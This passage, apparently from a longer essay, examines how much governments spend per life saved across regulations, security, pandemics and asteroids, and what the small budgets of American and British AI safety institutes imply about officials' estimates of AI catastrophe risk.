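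Morrall defends discounting lives by arguing that discounting costs but not lives leads to absurd choices. An agency would then prefer a rule that saved 100 lives in ten years to an equally expensive one that saved 99 immediately. Tengs adds that without discounting, a government would always do better to leave its money in the bank and save more lives later. Heinzerling replies that saving lives may become more expensive, that nobody can prevent today's pollution in 30 years' time, and that no real official would wait forever. The legal scholar John Donohue defended discounting in *Why we should discount the views of those who discount discounting*. Some discounting is probably reasonable, but 10% is very high for lives. The choice of rate can change the apparent price of a life more than any official's opinion of the danger can.

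Parker's *Grading the Government* adds that all of these studies depend on undisclosed data and treat guesses made before a rule took effect as measurements. Parker also found that two of the 185 measures account for two-thirds of the 60,000 lives, and nine account for 95%. Heinzerling traced over half of the possible gain to medicine and less than 2% to shifting money within EPA. The study behind the 60,000 figure therefore shows a few large missed opportunities, mostly in health care, and does not support the claim that foolish regulations kill 60,000 Americans a year.

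### How much of the spread is left

In Morrall's table, the cost per life varies 720,000-fold, from steering columns to formaldehyde. Dropping the rules that agencies never adopted narrows this range the most, to about 1,300-fold. The most expensive rule that took effect, a 1979 ban on a growth hormone for cattle, cost $132 million per life.

Removing the discounting narrows the gap again. At Morrall's 10% rate, a 24-year delay between the spending and the deaths it prevents multiplies the cost per life by about ten, and a 48-year delay multiplies it by about 100. Without discounting, the arsenic limit would therefore cost about 90 times as much per life as the steering columns if the delay was 24 years, and about ten times as much if it was 48. Heinzerling (2002), in *Reply to Dr. Tengs' Response*, says the effect of discounting can reach several orders of magnitude for some rules. Counting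 illnesses and wildlife would narrow the gap further, though nobody has worked out by how much.

The estimates are also rough. Tengs and colleagues list two figures for the same measure, controlling arsenic at glass plants, and they differ by a factor of 22 ($2.3 million and $51 million per life-year).

But the critics' corrections barely affect comparisons within medicine. Heart transplants cost about 670 times as much per life-year as sickle cell screening, and doctors actually did both, mainly to keep people alive. Morrall dismissed most of the specific criticism of his table in a 2003 paper, saying it rested on misrepresentations and mistakes. Even if the critics are right on every point, costs per life among real programmes still seem to differ by a factor of 100 or more, and sometimes by more than 1,000.

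### Prices paid and prices refused

A government can pay widely different amounts per life saved without being inconsistent. Someone who would pay up to $10 for a sandwich will also buy one for $3, so the $3 purchase is little evidence of the most he would pay. To find the most a government will pay, an observer has to compare the measures it adopted with those it turned down.

By that test, the agencies in Morrall's table look surprisingly consistent. Every rule they adopted cost $132 million or less per life saved, and every rule they rejected cost $142 million or more. They seem to have had a limit somewhere in between, about 40 times the $3.3 million that people would pay to save a statistical life, according to the average of 16 studies Morrall consulted.

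The table can't show cheap rules that agencies never considered. Parker (2006) complains in *The Empirical Roots of the 'Regulatory Reform' Movement* that most such lists can't reveal rules that are too weak or missing. Tengs's examples fill part of that gap. In 1992 about one in five Black newborns did not get sickle cell screening, which cost $236 per life-year, while the phosphorus plants had to install controls costing $5.4 million per life-year, about 23,000 times as much. Nobody doubted that sickle cell disease was real, and its odds were well enough known.

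The two decisions probably differ mainly because different institutions made them. States run newborn screening, while EPA issued the phosphorus controls. EPA rejected the controls in 1984 but issued them in February 1985, after a federal judge found the agency's head in contempt of court for failing to set the standards. EPA's view of the danger is very unlikely to have changed that much in a few months.

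A later court case had a similar effect. The economists Maureen Cropper and George Van Houtven studied how EPA chose its standards. Resources for the Future's *When Is a Life Too Costly to Save?* reports that EPA was more likely to choose an option if it cost less or saved more lives, so the agency did weigh costs against lives, even though the Clean Air Act didn't allow this. According to the pair's estimates, cited in Reason's *The Price of Life* (1994), EPA's air rules cost about $15 million per life saved until 1987, when a court required tighter controls. After that, each cancer case cost $194 million to avoid. Someone who assumed that EPA always put the same value on a life would have concluded that it suddenly thought the pollution was 13 times as dangerous.

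Laws differ in what they let agencies consider. Morrall notes that safety statutes usually ask for "reasonable" or "practicable" rules, whereas many health statutes call for something close to absolute protection. Viscusi also attributes the most expensive rules to restrictive mandates. An agency's spending may therefore reflect what Congress wrote decades earlier more than what its staff now believe.

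### What officials say a life is worth now

American agencies use similar official values of a statistical life. The Department of Transportation uses $13.7 million in 2024 dollars. The Department of Health and Human Services adopted a central value of $11.4 million in 2020 dollars, or nearly $14 million in 2024 dollars. The EPA's standard figure is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, or about $11.5 million in 2024 dollars.

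Britain's official values are much lower, and they differ between departments. For road safety, the government values preventing a death at a little over £2 million, between a fifth and a quarter of the American figure. The Treasury values a year of life in full health at £70,000 in 2020–21 prices, but the body that decides which drugs the health service should buy has usually refused to pay more than £20,000 to £30,000 for one. In December 2025, Britain agreed to raise that limit to between £25,000 and £35,000 as part of a trade deal with the United States over drug prices.

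The American values also matter less than they seem to, because officials decide when to apply them. In January 2026, The New York Times reported that the EPA would stop putting a dollar value on deaths avoided by reducing fine soot and ozone, two of the deadliest common air pollutants. The agency left those values out of its analysis of a rule on new gas turbines. It said the estimates were too uncertain and that it would still consider the health effects.

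EPA kept its official value of a life and didn't claim that soot had become safe. But if an analysis doesn't put a dollar value on a death, preventing it adds nothing to the benefits compared with a rule's cost. Someone who inferred probabilities from those calculations would conclude that the agency no longer believed soot was dangerous, though its dangers are among the best documented in public health.

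Discount rates have changed with the government too. In 2023 the Biden administration told agencies to discount most future benefits at 2% a year. The Trump administration withdrew that guidance in 2025 and returned to the older rates of 3% and 7%. At 2%, preventing a death 30 years from now counts for 55% as much as preventing one today, compared with 13% at 7%.

### Terrorists, pandemics and asteroids

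Car crashes and pollution kill people every year, whereas an AI catastrophe would happen rarely or only once. Governments' spending on other rare disasters is at least as uneven as their spending on car crashes and pollution.

In 2011 the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart calculated that the United States was spending about $75 billion a year more on domestic security than before the attacks of September 2001. They estimated that the extra spending would be worthwhile only if it stopped 1,667 attacks a year like the failed 2010 car bomb in Times Square, or more than four a day. They put an American's annual chance of dying in a terrorist attack between 1970 and 2007 at about 1 in 3.5 million, which is fewer than 90 deaths a year. Even if the extra spending had prevented 90 deaths a year, it would have cost more than $800 million for each death prevented.

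No official believed that terrorists would otherwise attack four times a day. Defenders of the spending could reasonably say that it also protects against something far worse, such as a nuclear bomb in a city, or that attacks do damage far beyond the deaths. But neither point explains why the government paid so much more per life for armed air marshals than for stronger cockpit doors. In 2008 Stewart and Mueller estimated that the doors cost about $800,000 per life saved and the marshals about $180 million, or 225 times as much. Both measures protect the same aircraft from the same hijackers, so the government can't have had a different probability in mind for each.

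Pandemics show the opposite problem. In September 2019 the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that a flu pandemic could kill up to half a million Americans and cost the economy between $413 billion and $3.79 trillion. There had been four flu pandemics in the previous hundred years or so, which suggests an annual chance of about 4%. At that rate, the expected loss was roughly $17 billion to $150 billion a year, far more than the government spent on preparing. Covid arrived within months and killed more than a million Americans.

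After Covid, the danger of pandemics was no longer speculative. In 2021 the Biden administration proposed spending $65 billion on pandemic preparedness over seven to ten years, but Congress provided only a small part of it. In August 2025 the health department cancelled nearly $500 million of projects to develop mRNA vaccines, the type manufacturers had produced fastest against Covid. The department said the vaccines didn't protect well enough against respiratory infections, which most specialists disputed. The decision reflects a view about vaccines, and perhaps politics, rather than a belief that pandemics have become less likely.

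Asteroids have the best-known odds. In 2010 the US National Research Council estimated that they kill an average of 91 people a year, with deaths from very rare disasters averaged over a very long time. NASA's budget for finding and deflecting asteroids has recently been about a quarter of a billion dollars a year, about 17 times the working budget of the US government's AI testing centre. If NASA's spending removed the whole danger, it would cost less than $3 million per expected death prevented worldwide, which is cheap by American standards.

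The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that an asteroid or comet destroys humanity's future within a century at about 1 in a million, which is 100,000 times lower than a 10% chance from AI. But astronomers know how to find asteroids and have already located more than 95% of those over a kilometre wide. In 2005 Congress gave NASA a precise target for finding smaller ones. Officials can measure what money for telescopes achieves, while nobody can say how much of the danger from AI a testing centre removes. In the rule p × L × r > C, the asteroid programme has a tiny p and a large r.

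### One danger, two probabilities

Suppose two factories each expose a million people to a chemical that kills 1 in 100,000 of them every year, or ten people per factory. Two agencies, each responsible for one factory, know this and remove the danger. One spends $1 million a year, or $100,000 per life saved, because the fix is cheap. The other spends $1 billion a year, or $100 million per life saved, because a court ordered it to.

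An observer who sees only the budgets, and assumes that both agencies value a life at $10 million, divides each budget by that figure. He concludes that the first agency expects to prevent one death every ten years, and so believes the risk is 1 in 10 million. He concludes that the second expects to prevent 100 deaths a year, and so believes the risk is 1 in 10,000. These estimates differ by a factor of 1,000, although both agencies know the true risk, which is 100 times the first estimate and a tenth of the second.

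The American and British AI institutes are a similar case. By Posner's method, which assumes that the money removes all the danger, the American centre's budget implied an annual chance of catastrophe of about 1 in 230 million. Britain spends roughly $80 million to protect 69 million people, whose lives it values at about $3 million each, which implies a chance of about 1 in 2.6 million. On these figures, British officials would seem to think catastrophe is nearly 90 times as likely as American officials do. But both groups read much of the same research and test many of the same models, so most of the difference probably comes from politics and institutions.

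The United States has failed to use some very cheap ways of saving lives even when it knew the odds, so its small AI budget doesn't show that officials think the danger is small. They might be neglecting AI risk as they neglected sickle cell screening in 1992 or pandemics in 2019.

The threshold for passing a strict licensing law also depends on how much Congress values lives. The figure of about 0.09% assumed that it used the official rate. If Congress valued the lives at risk from AI at a hundredth of that rate, the threshold would rise to 9%. A member could then consistently vote against the law while believing the risk was nearly as high as Elon Musk's lowest estimate.

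But uneven prices can't explain the whole gap. Musk's 10%, spread over ten years, is about 1% a year, which is 2.3 million times the 1 in 230 million implied by the American budget. Even if Congress valued lives at risk from AI at a thousandth of the official rate, which is about as extreme as the reliable comparisons get, the budget would still be more than 2,000 times too small to match Musk's estimate. An observer who knew only the budget could fairly conclude that Washington doesn't believe the 10% or doesn't think a testing centre would do much about it.

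He couldn't tell which of the two the government rejects. If officials thought the centre removed less than about 0.04% of the risk, the rest of the gap would disappear, and a small voluntary testing programme could easily be that ineffective. The gap is therefore strong evidence that the government doesn't see this spending as a good way to prevent a likely catastrophe, but much weaker evidence about how likely it thinks the catastrophe is.

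Comparing one institution's decisions over time removes some of the uncertainty, because its laws and habits change little. The EPA's choices before 1987 responded to the number of lives at stake, even though its price per life was odd. If Britain adds £120 million to its AI institute in a year when few other budgets grow as fast, that is some evidence that ministers have become more worried, whatever they think a life is worth.

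A senator who has voted for air marshals at $180 million per life saved can't easily object that an AI safety bill costs too much at $1 million per life saved. If he still opposes the bill, he must doubt that the danger is real or that the bill would reduce it, and voters can ask him which.
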